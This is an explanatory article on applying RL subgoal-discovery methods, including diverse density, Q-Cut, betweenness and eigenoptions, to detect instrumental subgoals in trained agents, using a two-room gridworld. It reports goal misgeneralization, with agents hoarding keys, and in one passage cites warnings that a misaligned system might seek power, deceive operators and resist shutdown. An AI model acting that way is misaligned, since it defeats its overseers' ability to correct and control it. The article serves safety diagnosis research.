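# Using subgoal discovery to detect instrumental subgoals in trained agents

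## What a subgoal is, and what it means for an agent to value one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. The environment returns a number, the reward, after each action, and training adjusts the agent to increase the total. A subgoal is an intermediate outcome on the way to that reward, such as reaching a door or picking up a key. Since about 2000, researchers have tried to help agents learn faster by building methods that find subgoals automatically, either from records of an agent's behaviour or from a map of the moves an environment allows.

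The same methods might also help identify what a trained agent is aiming for. The agent is usually a neural network, and nobody can simply read its aims from its weights. Someone could instead run a subgoal discovery method on its behaviour to see which states it treats as steps toward its goals. But a state can appear in the results for several reasons, and only some of them relate to the agent's goals.

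### Two rooms and a door

In a simple example, an agent moves across a floor of 19 cells, made up of two three-by-three rooms side by side and a single doorway cell between them. The agent starts in the top-left corner of the first room, and the goal is the bottom-right corner of the second. Each cell is a state, and in each state the agent has four actions: up, down, left and right. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state, and a trajectory, or run, is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. The shortest run takes eight moves.

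The agent receives a reward of 1 for the move that enters the goal, which ends the run, and 0 for every other move. Agents generally discount later rewards, so they learn to maximize the return, R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on, where γ is a number below 1. The value of a state is the expected return from there if the agent follows its policy. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the agent's whole task as choosing the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

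With γ at 0.9 and the best possible policy, a cell that lies d moves from the goal has a value of 0.9 to the power d − 1. The whole floor then looks like this:

| | Col. 1 | Col. 2 | Col. 3 | Col. 4 | Col. 5 | Col. 6 | Col. 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.59 | wall | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Middle | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.73 (doorway) | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Bottom | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.59 | wall | 0.90 | 1.00 | goal |

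An agent receives a reward for each step, and the value of a state is a forecast of the rewards that will follow it. The doorway has a value of 0.73 even though the reward for stepping into it is zero.

In a variant of the example, the door is locked, and the agent picks up a key by stepping on it in the bottom-left corner of the first room. A state now has to record whether the agent holds the key as well as where it stands, because an agent beside the door can go through only if it has the key. The shortest run increases to ten moves: two to the key, four to the doorway, and four to the goal.

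### Why researchers wanted subgoals

In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) extended the idea of an action to include policies that run for a stretch of time, which they named options. An option has a set of states where it may start, a policy to follow, and a rule giving the probability of stopping in each state. "Go to the doorway" is an option that may start anywhere in the first room and stops at the door. With only 19 cells, a designer can write this option by hand. In a large environment nobody knows in advance where the doorways are, so researchers look for methods that find them.

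Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, sort the hoped-for benefits into exploration, credit assignment and transfer, which together speed up learning. The two-room example illustrates all three. An agent that can commit to reaching the door gets to explore the second room much sooner than one that moves at random. Credit assignment means working out which earlier decisions led to the reward. A simple learner that updates one step at a time and repeats the same eight-move route needs eight successful runs before its value estimate for the starting cell reflects the reward. With a ready-made routine from the start to the doorway, it needs five. The routine also transfers to new tasks, because it stays useful wherever the goal is in the second room.

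To train an option, researchers typically give the agent an extra reward for reaching the subgoal, such as a doorway. This reward applies only within the option, and the environment still gives no reward for entering the doorway. So a reward for doorways in an agent's code may only mean that an algorithm once identified doorways as useful.

Nobody designed these methods to diagnose a finished agent. Klissarov and colleagues grade fifteen families of them on credit assignment, exploration and transfer. They also mention interpretability as a benefit, since people can follow a robot's plan more easily as "reach the stairs" than as forces on its joints. But that helps most when the agent has explicit options to inspect, and many trained agents have none. An early exception in practice is *Graying the black box* (2016), which examined trained deep Q-networks (neural networks that estimate the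 value of each available action) and reported detecting subgoals and skills in them. Even that paper proposed, among other uses, making the detected subgoals a component of a future learning algorithm.

Subgoal discovery was developed to help agents learn, where choosing a useless state as a subgoal only wastes some training time. In diagnosis, the same mistake produces a false claim about the agent. Bottleneck states such as doorways, which many routes must pass through, are useful for transfer because they lie on the way to many goals. For the same reason, finding one in an agent's runs is weak evidence of which goal the agent is pursuing. Klissarov and colleagues point out that bottlenecks mostly reflect which moves are possible, not where the reward lies.

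### Four claims about the same state

Suppose a detector, meaning any method that scores states and flags some as likely subgoals, flags one in the runs of a trained agent. Until somebody tests it, it is only a candidate state. Any of these might be true of it:

1. The environment forces every route to the goal through it.
2. This agent often visits it.
3. This agent pursues it as a means.
4. This agent now pursues it for its own sake.

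The doorway is a forced state because the floor plan makes every agent that reaches the goal pass through it, even one that moves at random. A state can also be frequent without being forced. For example, an agent that always walks along the top wall before turning down towards the door visits the top-right corner of the first room on every run. A route through the middle of the room is just as short, and the corner gives the agent no advantage.

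A definition of pursuit should not depend on feelings or conscious intent. An instrumental subgoal is an outcome that an agent brings about because it helps reach something else, and that it stops pursuing when it no longer helps. A terminal goal is an outcome that the agent pursues for its own sake, whether or not it leads to anything else. Both definitions depend on what the agent would do if circumstances changed, so recordings of its actual behavior are often not enough to tell which one applies. The same doorway can also be unavoidable, frequently visited and a means to a goal.

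In the locked version, three different agents can produce exactly the same trajectory, reaching the key at move two, the doorway at move six and the goal at move ten. The first plans the shortest route to the goal. The second acts as though the goal gave a reward of 1 and the key gave a separate reward w. The third replays a memorized list of ten moves regardless of what is in front of it. Recording a thousand such runs of each agent would not help distinguish them. Every run visits the key, as every successful run must, but the planner treats the key as a means, the key-seeker treats it partly as an end, and the memorizer is not pursuing it in any useful sense.

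If we leave the door unlocked, the planner ignores the key and finishes in eight moves. For the key-seeker, fetching the key delays the goal by two moves, which cuts the goal's contribution to its return from 0.478 to 0.387, but the key adds 0.9w, so it still fetches the key whenever w is above roughly 0.10. If the key is worth less than a tenth of the goal, even this test won't reveal that the agent values it. The memorizer also makes the detour, but if we move the key to another corner, it still walks to the corner where the key used to be. A formal test for whether a subgoal is a means has to build on changes of this kind.

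Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) observed something close to the key-seeker in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents in mazes that held keys and chests. Opening a chest used up a key, and only chests gave a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so practically every key was useful. When the experimenters reversed the ratio, the agents went out of their way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, though only half the keys could be of any use. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the run trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory at the top of the screen.

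A program generated the mazes, so a memorized list of moves cannot explain this behaviour, and agents that valued keys purely as a means should have stopped seeking them once they had more than enough. It is harder to say whether the agents "wanted" keys or had only learned a crude rule that worked without counting them. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other objectives might fit the behaviour in their experiments. By the definitions above, though, the agents had stopped treating keys purely as a means.

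In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the task and defined its ambiguity precisely. They compare the true goal with a proxy goal, a different reward that favours much the same behaviour in training. The true goal rewards only chests, while the proxy also rewards keys. They call a maze non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests nearly meet this definition, while mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests mostly distinguish the two goals.

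The researchers then varied the share of telling mazes in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten. Under the standard method, which samples mazes from a fixed mix, agents kept over-collecting keys until the share reached about one in ten, though they scored well on ordinary mazes. The researchers also proved that when telling situations are rare enough, some policy that pursues the proxy is nearly optimal in training. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a policy, but the experiments suggest that it often does.

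### Why a high value estimate does not settle the matter

Ranking states by the agent's value function mostly ranks them by closeness to the goal, so it can't replace looking at the agent's behaviour. In the table of values, value rises at every step towards the reward, so seven cells in the second room have a higher value than the doorway. The top-left cell of that room has the same value as the doorway, 0.73, though no shortest route from the start to the goal passes through that cell.

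In the locked version, stepping onto the key raises the agent's value from 0.43 to 0.48, the same proportional gain as any other step along the best route. Comparing values in the same cell is more informative. Beside the locked door, the value is 0.66 with the key and 0.35 without it. This difference shows that the key is useful for earning the environment's reward, but not that the agent fetches it for that reason.

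All this assumes that the value function is accurate and that the agent acts on it, and either assumption may not hold. Many agents have two learned parts, an actor that picks actions and a critic that estimates value to guide the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues compared the two in CoinRun, a platform game. They trained the agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The trained critic gave its highest values to the end of the level, with no discernible difference when a coin was visible. They then made the end wall permeable. An actor pursuing what the critic valued most should have stopped at the wall or come back to it, but this one went through and kept moving right in all 114 cases. Someone inferring the agent's goal from its critic would therefore have wrongly identified the wall as the goal.

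### What a diagnosis would be good for

The experiments with keys and coins worked because Langosco and colleagues first hypothesized a mistaken objective, such as moving right or gathering keys, and then changed the levels to expose it. Outside a small game, there are many possible intermediate aims, and a test covers only the ones that somebody thought of. A detector that scores every state could flag an aim that nobody expected. This is the main reason to want such a tool for safety work, and it would be useful even if most of the candidates it flagged were false positives.

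Some of those aims could matter a good deal. Langosco and colleagues warn that a capable system with the wrong goal might seek power or deceive its operators for instrumental reasons, and might prevent them from shutting it down. Instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with many different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, suggests a few aims to look for first. Making the system more capable does not solve this problem. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a policy with a better model of its environment may plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

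The remedy also depends on whether the agent pursues the key as a means or as an end. If it fetches the key only to get through the door, leaving the door unlocked will stop the behavior, but an agent that pursues keys for their own sake will keep fetching them until someone retrains it.

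## Finding subgoals by comparing successful and failed runs

The oldest way to find subgoals needs only recorded runs, though in most versions somebody must also mark each run as a success or a failure. It doesn't require a map of the environment or access to the network's internals.

An early system by Digney (1998), described in *Learning Hierarchical Control Structure for Multiple Tasks and Changing Environments*, had a simulated robot build its own hierarchy of behaviours over a series of related tasks. According to McGovern and Barto (2001) in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through the Discovery of Useful Subgoals*, the system picked out states that the agent visited often or where the reward changed steeply.

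Counting every visit to a state is a poor way to find doorways, because a learning agent spends most of its time wandering inside rooms and crosses a doorway in a step or two. In McGovern and Barto's 21-by-10 grid with two rooms, the doorway did not stand out when they counted every visit. It did when they counted only the first visit to each state in each run, but the results were noisy. Neither method uses failed runs, which could help exclude states that the agent visits whether or not it succeeds.

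### Diverse density, step by step

*Automatic Discovery of Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning Using Diverse Density* (McGovern and Barto, 2001) introduced an alternative that treats each run as a bag of states. Successful runs are positive bags and failed runs are negative ones. The experimenter defines success, for instance as reaching the goal at all or reaching it within some number of steps. The method then searches for a state that appears in every positive bag and in no negative bag.

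Diverse density measures how well a state fits that description. For a state s, the score is

DD(s) = ∏₊ [1 − ∏ₓ (1 − p(x, s))] × ∏₋ [∏ₓ (1 − p(x, s))]

where ∏₊ multiplies over the successful runs, ∏₋ over the failed runs, and ∏ₓ over the states x in one run. The quantity p(x, s) is the probability that a visit to x counts as a visit to s. It follows a bell curve, highest when x is s itself and falling towards 0 with distance. So each successful run contributes the probability that at least one of its states counts as s, and each failed run contributes the probability that none does.

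After every run, the algorithm adds a bag, recomputes the scores and notes the peaks, which are the states with the highest scores. Early peaks are unreliable, so it keeps a running tally for each state, starting at zero. Whenever a state is a peak, its tally c changes to λ(c + 1), where λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.9, the tally of a state that peaks every time goes from 0.9 to 1.71 to 2.44, approaching 9. A state becomes a subgoal when its tally passes a threshold, unless a hand-written filter excludes it. The filter removes states near the start and the goal, which score well only because successful runs begin and end there.

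The algorithm then creates an option for reaching the subgoal. The option can start in any state that the agent passed through within a set number of steps before the subgoal, and it stops when the agent reaches the subgoal or leaves those states. The algorithm trains the option's policy by replaying the saved runs with a reward of −1 per step, so shorter routes score higher. Diagnosis requires only the list of subgoals, not the options.

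### The score by hand

In this example, three runs on the 19-cell floor succeed in eight moves. Two follow the top wall, turn down at the top-right corner of the first room and go through the doorway. The third moves down one cell, crosses the middle of the room to the doorway, and finishes along the bottom wall of the second room. In a fourth run, which fails, the agent paces up and down the left-hand wall until an eight-move limit ends the run. For the bell curve, p = exp(−d²), where d is the straight-line distance in cells.

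All three successful runs cross the doorway, so each contributes a factor of 1. The failed run comes no nearer than three cells and contributes 0.999, so the doorway scores 0.999. For the top-right corner, the two runs along the wall contribute 1 each. The third successful run passes right beside the corner and contributes 0.54, and the failed run contributes 0.92. Multiplying these factors gives the corner a score of 0.50.

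Now suppose the failed run gets through the doorway, turns the wrong way and runs out of time in the top-right corner of the second room. That run's factor for the doorway is 0, so the doorway's score drops from 0.999 to 0. The score for the corner of the first room falls only to 0.24, so that corner now outranks the doorway.

The survey by Klissarov and colleagues gives a simpler formula, which replaces the bell curve with P, the number of visits to s divided by the length of the run. The score multiplies together P for each successful run and 1 − P for each failed run. Each run in the example contains nine cells, counting the start, so the doorway scores (1/9)³, or 0.00137. If the failed run crosses the doorway, the score falls by only a ninth.

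| | Original, failed run stays in first room | Original, failed run crosses doorway | Simplified, failed run stays in first room | Simplified, failed run crosses doorway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doorway | 0.999 | 0 | 0.00137 | 0.00122 |
| Top-right corner | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |

The original version rules out a state if one failed run passes through it, but gives partial credit for a successful run that passes close by. The simplified version instead rules out a state if one successful run misses it. Failed runs count for less, since it takes six through the doorway to halve the doorway's score. The simplified version also gives a higher score to a cell where the agent lingers.

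Even before the failed run reaches the doorway, the doorway scores slightly lower under the original formula than the goal and the cell just beyond the doorway, which both score 1.000. A filter can remove the goal, but the neighbouring cell is as unavoidable as the doorway, so this kind of detector finds a neighbourhood more reliably than a single state.

### What the first experiments found

McGovern and Barto tested the method in their two-room grid with the goal in the bottom-right corner. The agent started each run at a random place in the left-hand room, and one move in ten went in a random direction. Over 30 repetitions, the average score after 25 runs peaked near the doorway, and most of the subgoals the agents chose were there too. The agents added their options at around run 20 and from then on learned to reach the goal faster than agents without options, by more than one standard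 deviation. The options also sped up learning after McGovern and Barto moved the goal to the upper corner and made the moves less reliable.

The method also worked outside a grid. A simulated robot had to find a ball, pick it up and put it down near a wall without hitting the wall. The discovered subgoal was to be close to the ball and facing it, which the robot must do before it can grip the ball.

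But the gridworld experiment used no negative bags. Every run that reached the goal counted as positive, however long it took, so the doorway result came entirely from what successful runs had in common. McGovern and Barto acknowledged that failed runs that pass through useful states could be a problem, and suggested reducing the influence of negative examples.

Kretchmar, Feil and Bansal (2003), in *Improved Automatic Discovery of Subgoals for Options in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, tried the method on a larger two-room problem and had much less success. To find any useful subgoals, they had to set the number of runs, their length and the moment to start recording precisely. Even then the method worked only sporadically. It usually failed because good candidates had also appeared in failed runs. They point out that this problem gets worse as the agent gathers more data, since each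 additional failed run is another chance to eliminate the doorway. They also objected to using physical distance. On the 19-cell floor, the top corners on either side of the dividing wall are two cells apart in a straight line, but the agent needs four moves to get from one to the other.

Their own method uses only successful runs. It scores each state by multiplying the share of those runs that contain it by a weight that is highest midway between start and goal. In a test on 50 recorded runs, it correctly picked one of the two doorway cells. The weighting suits a doorway in the middle of a route, but subgoals can also come earlier or later. In the locked version of the two-room example, the agent reaches the key at move two of ten and the doorway at move six. Before a final bell-curve adjustment, the weights are 0.4 for the key and 0.8 for the doorway, though the agent needs both equally.

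### Labelling the runs of a trained agent

These experiments used agents that were still learning and therefore failed often. *Enhancing Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning through Change Point Detection in Time Series* (Arumugam, Fan and Liu, 2026) still describes bottlenecks as states that many successful runs visit and failed runs seldom do. But a fully trained agent may hardly ever fail, and its failures may look much like its successes. Suppose a trained agent has eight moves to cross the 19-cell floor, but one slip costs it a move or two and it misses the deadline. It still crosses the doorway by move six at the latest, so the original formula gives the doorway a score of zero because of that single failure.

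The evaluator could get more failures from early in training, but those runs come from a different policy. Comparing them with the finished agent's successes would reveal what changed during training, including habits that serve no purpose. For example, if the agent had learned to walk along the top wall for no reason, the comparison would make the corner look important.

Another way to get failed runs is to disturb the trained agent. *Where Success Breaks* (2026) runs a trained robot-control policy in many parallel simulations and adds randomness to its actions to find where it fails. This produces many failures, but they show where the task leaves little room for error. A narrow ledge, for example, would cause failures for agents with many different goals.

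Agents that take their goal as an input may fail at some goals without any interference. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) maps the behaviour of such agents' policies in an 8-by-8 grid with a narrow passage. In one example, the agent seldom reached a goal near the passage because its policy led it into walls or into nearby states where it got stuck. Such failures can happen near the bottleneck that a detector is supposed to find, so a strict score could rule out that bottleneck.

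If no failures are available, the evaluator can only look for what the successful runs share. The system in *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (2026) uses separate instructions in this case to look for non-obvious choices common to all the successful runs. In a gridworld, though, shared states may simply reflect a habit. Course slides from UT Austin, *Automatically Learning Useful Subgoals/Options*, include the case of a task with several valid routes. If the first room had two doors and learning agents used both, neither door would appear in every successful run. But if a trained agent always took the same door, that door would appear in every successful run even though the agent could have used the other.

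A harder problem is that the scores depend on how the evaluator defines success. The key-seeker from the previous section fetches the key even when the door is unlocked, so it reaches the goal in ten moves. With no time limit, every run succeeds and the key gets a top score, but with a limit of eight moves, every run fails and the key scores zero. The agent acts the same way up to the cutoff in both cases, and the key is just as important to its behavior.

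The success label can also track an outcome the agent isn't pursuing. The CoinRun agent that Langosco and colleagues studied kept heading right whether or not it got the coin. If an evaluator scattered coins around the levels and counted only runs that collected one as successes, the comparison would pick out whatever brought the agent into contact with coins. That result would reflect the layout of the levels, because the agent would still be heading for the right-hand end.

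As a precaution, the evaluator can score the same runs under several definitions of success, such as reaching the goal, holding the key or touching the far wall. If a candidate subgoal appears under only one definition, the evaluator knows that the result depends on that definition. But somebody still has to think of the definition that matches the agent's actual goal, which may be unexpected.

### Doing without labels

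Klissarov and colleagues also describe the need for labels as a drawback of diverse density. They point to a solution by Stolle and Precup (2002), who looked for states that an agent visits repeatedly while solving many different tasks. This method suits an agent that can accept different goals, but it will tend to miss a state that matters for only one of them.

Şimşek and Barto (2004), in *Using Relative Novelty to Identify Useful Temporal Abstractions in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for states that lead into a region the agent has not visited recently, without using success labels or the task's reward. A state's novelty is 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited it since the last reset. For a group of states, n is the average number of visits. Relative novelty is the novelty of a state and those that followed it, divided by the novelty of those that came before. If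 the cells before a doorway average nine visits, and the doorway and the cells after it have one each, the doorway has a relative novelty of 3.

The method classifies each state in a sequence as a subgoal or not. To calibrate it, Şimşek and Barto recorded 1,000 random walks of 1,000 steps each in a two-room grid. The doorway scored above 2 about 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.56% for other cells. Because even a doorway seldom scores that high, the method flags a state only after repeated high scores. With their settings, a state with 100 scores needs at least seven above 2.

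They then ran it on learning agents. In the two-room grid, which they had also used for calibration, it flagged the doorway in 25 of 30 repetitions, and 96% of all the subgoals it found were within two steps of the doorway. In a six-room grid, it found about 15 subgoals per repetition, of which 30% were doorways and another 24% were one step from a doorway. It also worked on a taxi-driving task, in which 78% of the subgoals were states where the agent had reached the passenger or picked them up.

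Relative novelty finds no subgoals in the runs of an efficient trained agent. An agent that takes the eight-move route never enters the same cell twice, so if the visit counts reset at the start of each run, every cell it enters has a novelty of 1 and every relative novelty score is 1. An evaluator could still find the doorway by recording random walks on the same floor, but that result wouldn't depend on the trained agent.

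## Finding subgoals in the graph of possible moves

Random walks reveal the doorway on the 19-cell floor because they reveal the floor plan. In another family of methods, researchers work directly from the floor plan, mapping every possible move and looking for narrow places in the map.

A transition graph maps the agent's possible moves. Each state is a node, and an edge runs from one state to another if some action can take the agent there in one step. Edges have a direction because the agent can't undo some moves. In a taxi-driving task, for example, a driver who has picked up a passenger can't go back to the state where the passenger is still waiting. Edges can also have weights, such as the penalty for a move or the number of times an agent has made it.

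The 19-cell floor has 26 pairs of adjacent cells, 12 in each room and 2 at the doorway. In the locked version, the graph has 27 nodes, because the agent can be in 8 cells without the key and in all 19 with it. (It can't stand on the key's cell without picking the key up.)

For a small simulated environment, a programmer can list the graph's edges using the environment's rules. Otherwise, a program has to add each edge when an agent first makes that move, so the graph leaves out any place the agent has never been.

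### Cutting the graph at its narrowest point

Menache, Mannor and Shimkin (2002), in *Q-Cut*, treated the graph as a network of pipes. They chose a source state s and a target state t, then looked for the cheapest set of edges whose removal would separate the two. This set is the minimum cut. It splits the states into a group Nₛ around the source and a group Nₜ around the target. Its cost is the total capacity of the edges leading from Nₛ to Nₜ, where the capacity of an edge is

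c(i→j) = n(i→j) / n(i)

Here n(i→j) is how often the agent has moved from i to j, and n(i) is how often it has visited i. Menache and colleagues found that this ratio identified bottlenecks best. Raw counts would make areas the agent visits often near the start look wide, and giving every edge the same capacity would ignore how the agent moves.

If an agent moves at random on the 19-cell floor, it enters the doorway on a quarter of its visits to the cell just before it, so the edge from that cell to the doorway has a capacity of 0.25. Separating the starting corner from the rest would mean cutting two edges with a total capacity of 0.5, so the minimum cut is at the doorway. But the edge from the doorway into the second room also has a capacity of 0.25. The algorithm flags the state at the far end of each edge it cuts, so it might flag either the doorway or the cell beyond it.

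To check that the cut separates two sizeable regions, the algorithm then computes |Nₛ| × |Nₜ| / A, where A is the number of edges cut. Cutting just before the doorway scores 9 × 10 / 1 = 90, while isolating the starting corner scores 1 × 18 / 2 = 9. If the score is above a threshold, the algorithm creates an option for reaching the flagged state.

Menache and colleagues tested Q-Cut under the same conditions as McGovern and Barto's two-room experiment, cutting the graph every 1,000 steps. Averaged over 50 runs, learning improved noticeably within 2 to 3 episodes and was nearly optimal after 20 to 30. They say diverse density took about 25 episodes to produce any significant improvement, but their learning curves compare Q-Cut only with an ordinary learner that has no options. In a six-room maze, a version that keeps subdividing the graph found its first bottleneck halfway through the first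 episode, on average, and two more during the second.

In those two-room tests, the cut's target was the agent's goal. That is reasonable for an agent learning a known task, but someone diagnosing a trained agent would have to name its destination in advance, and the destination may be what they want to find out. Q-Cut can also flag places that an agent rarely uses. Menache and colleagues note that in a maze with two passages, the cut includes both even if the agent took the same one on most of its successful runs.

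### Counting the shortest routes

Betweenness avoids the need to choose a source and a target by considering every possible pair. Şimşek and Barto (2008), in *Skill characterization based on betweenness*, give each state v the score

b(v) = Σ wₛₜ × σₛₜ(v) / σₛₜ

where the sum covers every ordered pair of other states s and t. The number of shortest routes from s to t is σₛₜ, and σₛₜ(v) is how many of them pass through v. The weight wₛₜ says how much that journey matters. If every weight is 1, a state scores a full point for each journey that has to pass through it and a fraction for each journey that could go another way. A state is a subgoal if none of its neighbours has a higher score.

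The floor has 18 cells besides the doorway, which make 18 × 17 = 306 ordered pairs. In 162 of these pairs, the two cells are in different rooms, so the doorway scores 162. The cell just inside the first room scores slightly more, at 170. Every journey between the other 8 cells of that room and the 10 cells outside the room goes through this cell, which gives 160 points counting both directions. Journeys within the room, such as the one between the two corners on either side of the cell, add another 10.

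| | Col. 1 | Col. 2 | Col. 3 | Col. 4 | Col. 5 | Col. 6 | Col. 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 3 | 23 | 19 | wall | 19 | 23 | 3 |
| Middle | 23 | 88 | 170 | 162 (doorway) | 170 | 88 | 23 |
| Bottom | 3 | 23 | 19 | wall | 19 | 23 | 3 |

So the two cells beside the doorway count as subgoals, but the doorway itself does not. Şimşek and Barto found the same pattern in their two-room grid. As with diverse density, a high score marks a region rather than an exact cell.

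Betweenness also picks out the key in the locked version. The agent must pick up the key to get from any of the 8 states without it to any of the other 18 states with it. These 144 journeys, plus a few short routes around the corner, give the key a score of about 147, well above the scores of the neighbouring states. Unlike the method of Kretchmar and colleagues, betweenness doesn't penalise the key for coming early in the route.

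A researcher can use the weights to take reward into account. In tic-tac-toe, Şimşek and Barto gave a weight of 1 to routes that ended in a win and 0 to all others. The highest-scoring position gave the agent two ways to set up a fork, a double threat that wins on the next turn. On the 19-cell floor, a researcher could count only the journey from the start to the goal. The doorway and the cells on either side of it would then score 1, and the centre of each room would score two thirds. If the goal were in the first room, the doorway would score 0.

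Reward can also affect the search for subgoals through the penalty for each move, which changes which routes are shortest. Şimşek and Barto built a grid without walls in which moves from dark squares had a penalty of 0.1 and moves from light squares had a penalty of 0.001. Low-penalty gaps between high-penalty areas worked like doorways. A version of their method that builds small graphs from a random walk found these gaps. Relative novelty, the method from 2004, found fewer than 0.05 subgoals per trial in this grid, scattered at random.

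To test whether these subgoals help learning, Şimşek and Barto compared three agents. One had only the basic actions, another also had options for reaching the high-betweenness states, and a control agent had the same number of options for reaching randomly chosen states. In three environments, including the two-room grid, each agent worked through 100 tasks with random goals. The betweenness options greatly reduced the number of steps needed. Random options also sometimes helped, but much less, so the benefit didn't come simply from having options.

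Unlike diverse density, betweenness finds bottlenecks that aren't on the way to the current goal, which Şimşek and Barto count as an advantage. In a diagnosis, though, those bottlenecks would be false positives, because a door that the agent never needs would score as highly as one that it uses on every run.

### Splitting the graph with an eigenvector

A third approach is to give every state a number, keeping the numbers of neighbouring states as close together as possible. To do this, researchers use a matrix called the graph Laplacian, L = D − A. The adjacency matrix A has a 1 for each pair of neighbouring states and 0 elsewhere, and D lists each state's number of neighbours along its diagonal. For any list of numbers e, one per state,

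eᵀLe = Σ (eᵢ − eⱼ)²

where the sum covers each pair of neighbours once. Giving every state the same number makes this zero, which is the trivial solution. The best solution whose numbers add up to zero (with their overall size fixed) is the eigenvector with the second-smallest eigenvalue, also known as the Fiedler vector.

Scaled to a maximum of 1, this vector is 0 at the doorway of the 19-cell floor and 0.65 in the cell just beyond it. Values in the rest of the second room range from 0.82 to 1, with the maximum in the two far corners. The first room has the same values with a minus sign. The values change most on either side of the doorway because only one edge connects it to each room. Splitting the states into positive and negative therefore divides the graph at the doorway, where it is most weakly connected.

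The second eigenvalue measures how well connected the graph is. It is about 0.08 for the two rooms, and removing the dividing wall to make a single three-by-seven room would raise it to about 0.20.

Şimşek, Wolfe and Barto (2005), in *Identifying Useful Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning by Local Graph Partitioning*, used this kind of vector in a local alternative to Q-Cut, called L-Cut. It builds a graph from only the most recent steps and looks for a split into two blocks, A and B, that minimizes

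NCut(A, B) = cut(A, B) / vol(A) + cut(B, A) / vol(B)

where cut(A, B) is the number of recorded moves from A to B and vol(A) is the number of recorded moves that started in A. Each fraction estimates the chance that the agent will leave its block on the next move. If an agent on the 19-cell floor made every possible move once, a split just before the doorway would score 1/25 + 1/27, or 0.08, and splitting off a corner would score 1.04.

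Finding the exact minimum is computationally hard, so L-Cut sorts the states by their values in the eigenvector and tries every split that preserves that order. It needs no source or target. But a graph built from a short stretch of experience can contain a gap that doesn't exist in the environment, because the agent happened not to cross that area. L-Cut therefore accepts a state as a subgoal only if it borders a good cut in at least about a quarter of the graphs that contain it.

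With graphs built from up to 500 steps, L-Cut found exactly one subgoal in each of 50 trials in a two-room grid. It was the doorway in 34 trials and a cell next to it in the other 16. In the taxi task, L-Cut found about 12 subgoals per trial, and 93.2% of them were states where the taxi had reached the passenger or picked them up. Agents with options for reaching these subgoals learned much faster in the early episodes than agents without them, and later did slightly better than agents using relative novelty.

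Şimşek and colleagues argue that a local graph can also reveal bottlenecks that are hard to find in a global one. They describe a grid with a shortcut between two distant squares. The best cut of the whole graph includes the shortcut but also runs through open floor, so it picks up 20 irrelevant states. In a graph of a few hundred recent steps, the shortcut may be the only link between two clusters.

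### Eigenoptions and far corners

The same mathematics can lead to very different subgoals. Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2017), in *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, turned each eigenvector e into a reward for moving from state s to state s′:

r(s, s′) = e(s′) − e(s)

An agent trained on this reward moves towards the state with the largest value in the vector and stops where it can gain nothing more. Flipping the vector's signs gives a second option that moves the opposite way. These options are called eigenoptions.

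Using the vector above, an agent starting in the top-left corner of the first room would head for a far corner of the second. Its largest rewards would come from the moves into and out of the doorway, but it would pass through without stopping. L-Cut finds where the vector's numbers change fastest, while an eigenoption ends where they peak.

The smallest eigenvalues correspond to directions along which a random walk spreads slowly, and the ends of those directions are often far corners. These corners are hard to reach by chance, so they are good targets for exploration. Machado and colleagues found that, in a grid of four rooms, the fifth eigenoption was the first to end at a doorway.

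They also found that doorway options can make exploration worse. They measured the average number of decisions a random walker needs to get from one randomly chosen state to another. In the four-room grid, adding only options that lead to doorways increased this number, because the options kept pulling the walker back to the doors before it could reach a corner. Adding only a few eigenoptions also made exploration worse, but larger sets helped, and agents learned best with 64.

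Jinnai, Park and colleagues (2019) directly targeted the hardest-to-reach pairs of states in *Discovering Options for Exploration by Minimizing Cover Time*. Their algorithm finds the states with the highest and lowest values in the second eigenvector, adds options linking them in both directions, then recomputes the eigenvector and repeats. On the 19-cell floor, the first link could run from the start to the goal, because both are far corners.

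They compared expected cover time, the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every state. In a four-room grid, this was 1,094.8 steps without options, 695.9 with eight options based on eigenoptions, and 672.0 with eight of their own. The comparison used a simplified form of eigenoption that can start in only one state, so it doesn't show how the full version would have performed.

These results support using eigenoptions for exploration, but the corners they lead to would be poor candidates for instrumental subgoals when diagnosing an agent. An agent with a goal in the second room has to cross the doorway, but it has no reason to visit a far corner unless the goal is there.

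### Rooms, wings and floors

A large building has bottlenecks at several scales: a desk in a room, a room on a corridor, a floor reached by a lift. A single list of subgoals mixes these scales together. Mannor, Menache and colleagues (2004), in *Dynamic Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning via Clustering*, took a step towards separating them by dividing the graph into regions and training options that move from one region to another. The subgoal is then to enter the next region rather than to reach a particular state.

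Evans and Şimşek (2023), in *Creating Multi-Level Skill Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning*, extended this to several levels. They look for a division with high modularity, meaning many edges inside the regions and few between them:

Q = Σ (eᵢᵢ − ρ aᵢ²)

In the sum over regions, eᵢᵢ is the share of all edges that lie inside region i, aᵢ is the share with at least one end in it, and ρ sets how strongly the formula penalizes large regions. With ρ at 1, treating the whole 19-cell floor as one region scores 0. Splitting it into two regions, one for each room with the doorway attached to either, scores 0.42. Making the doorway a third region lowers the score slightly.

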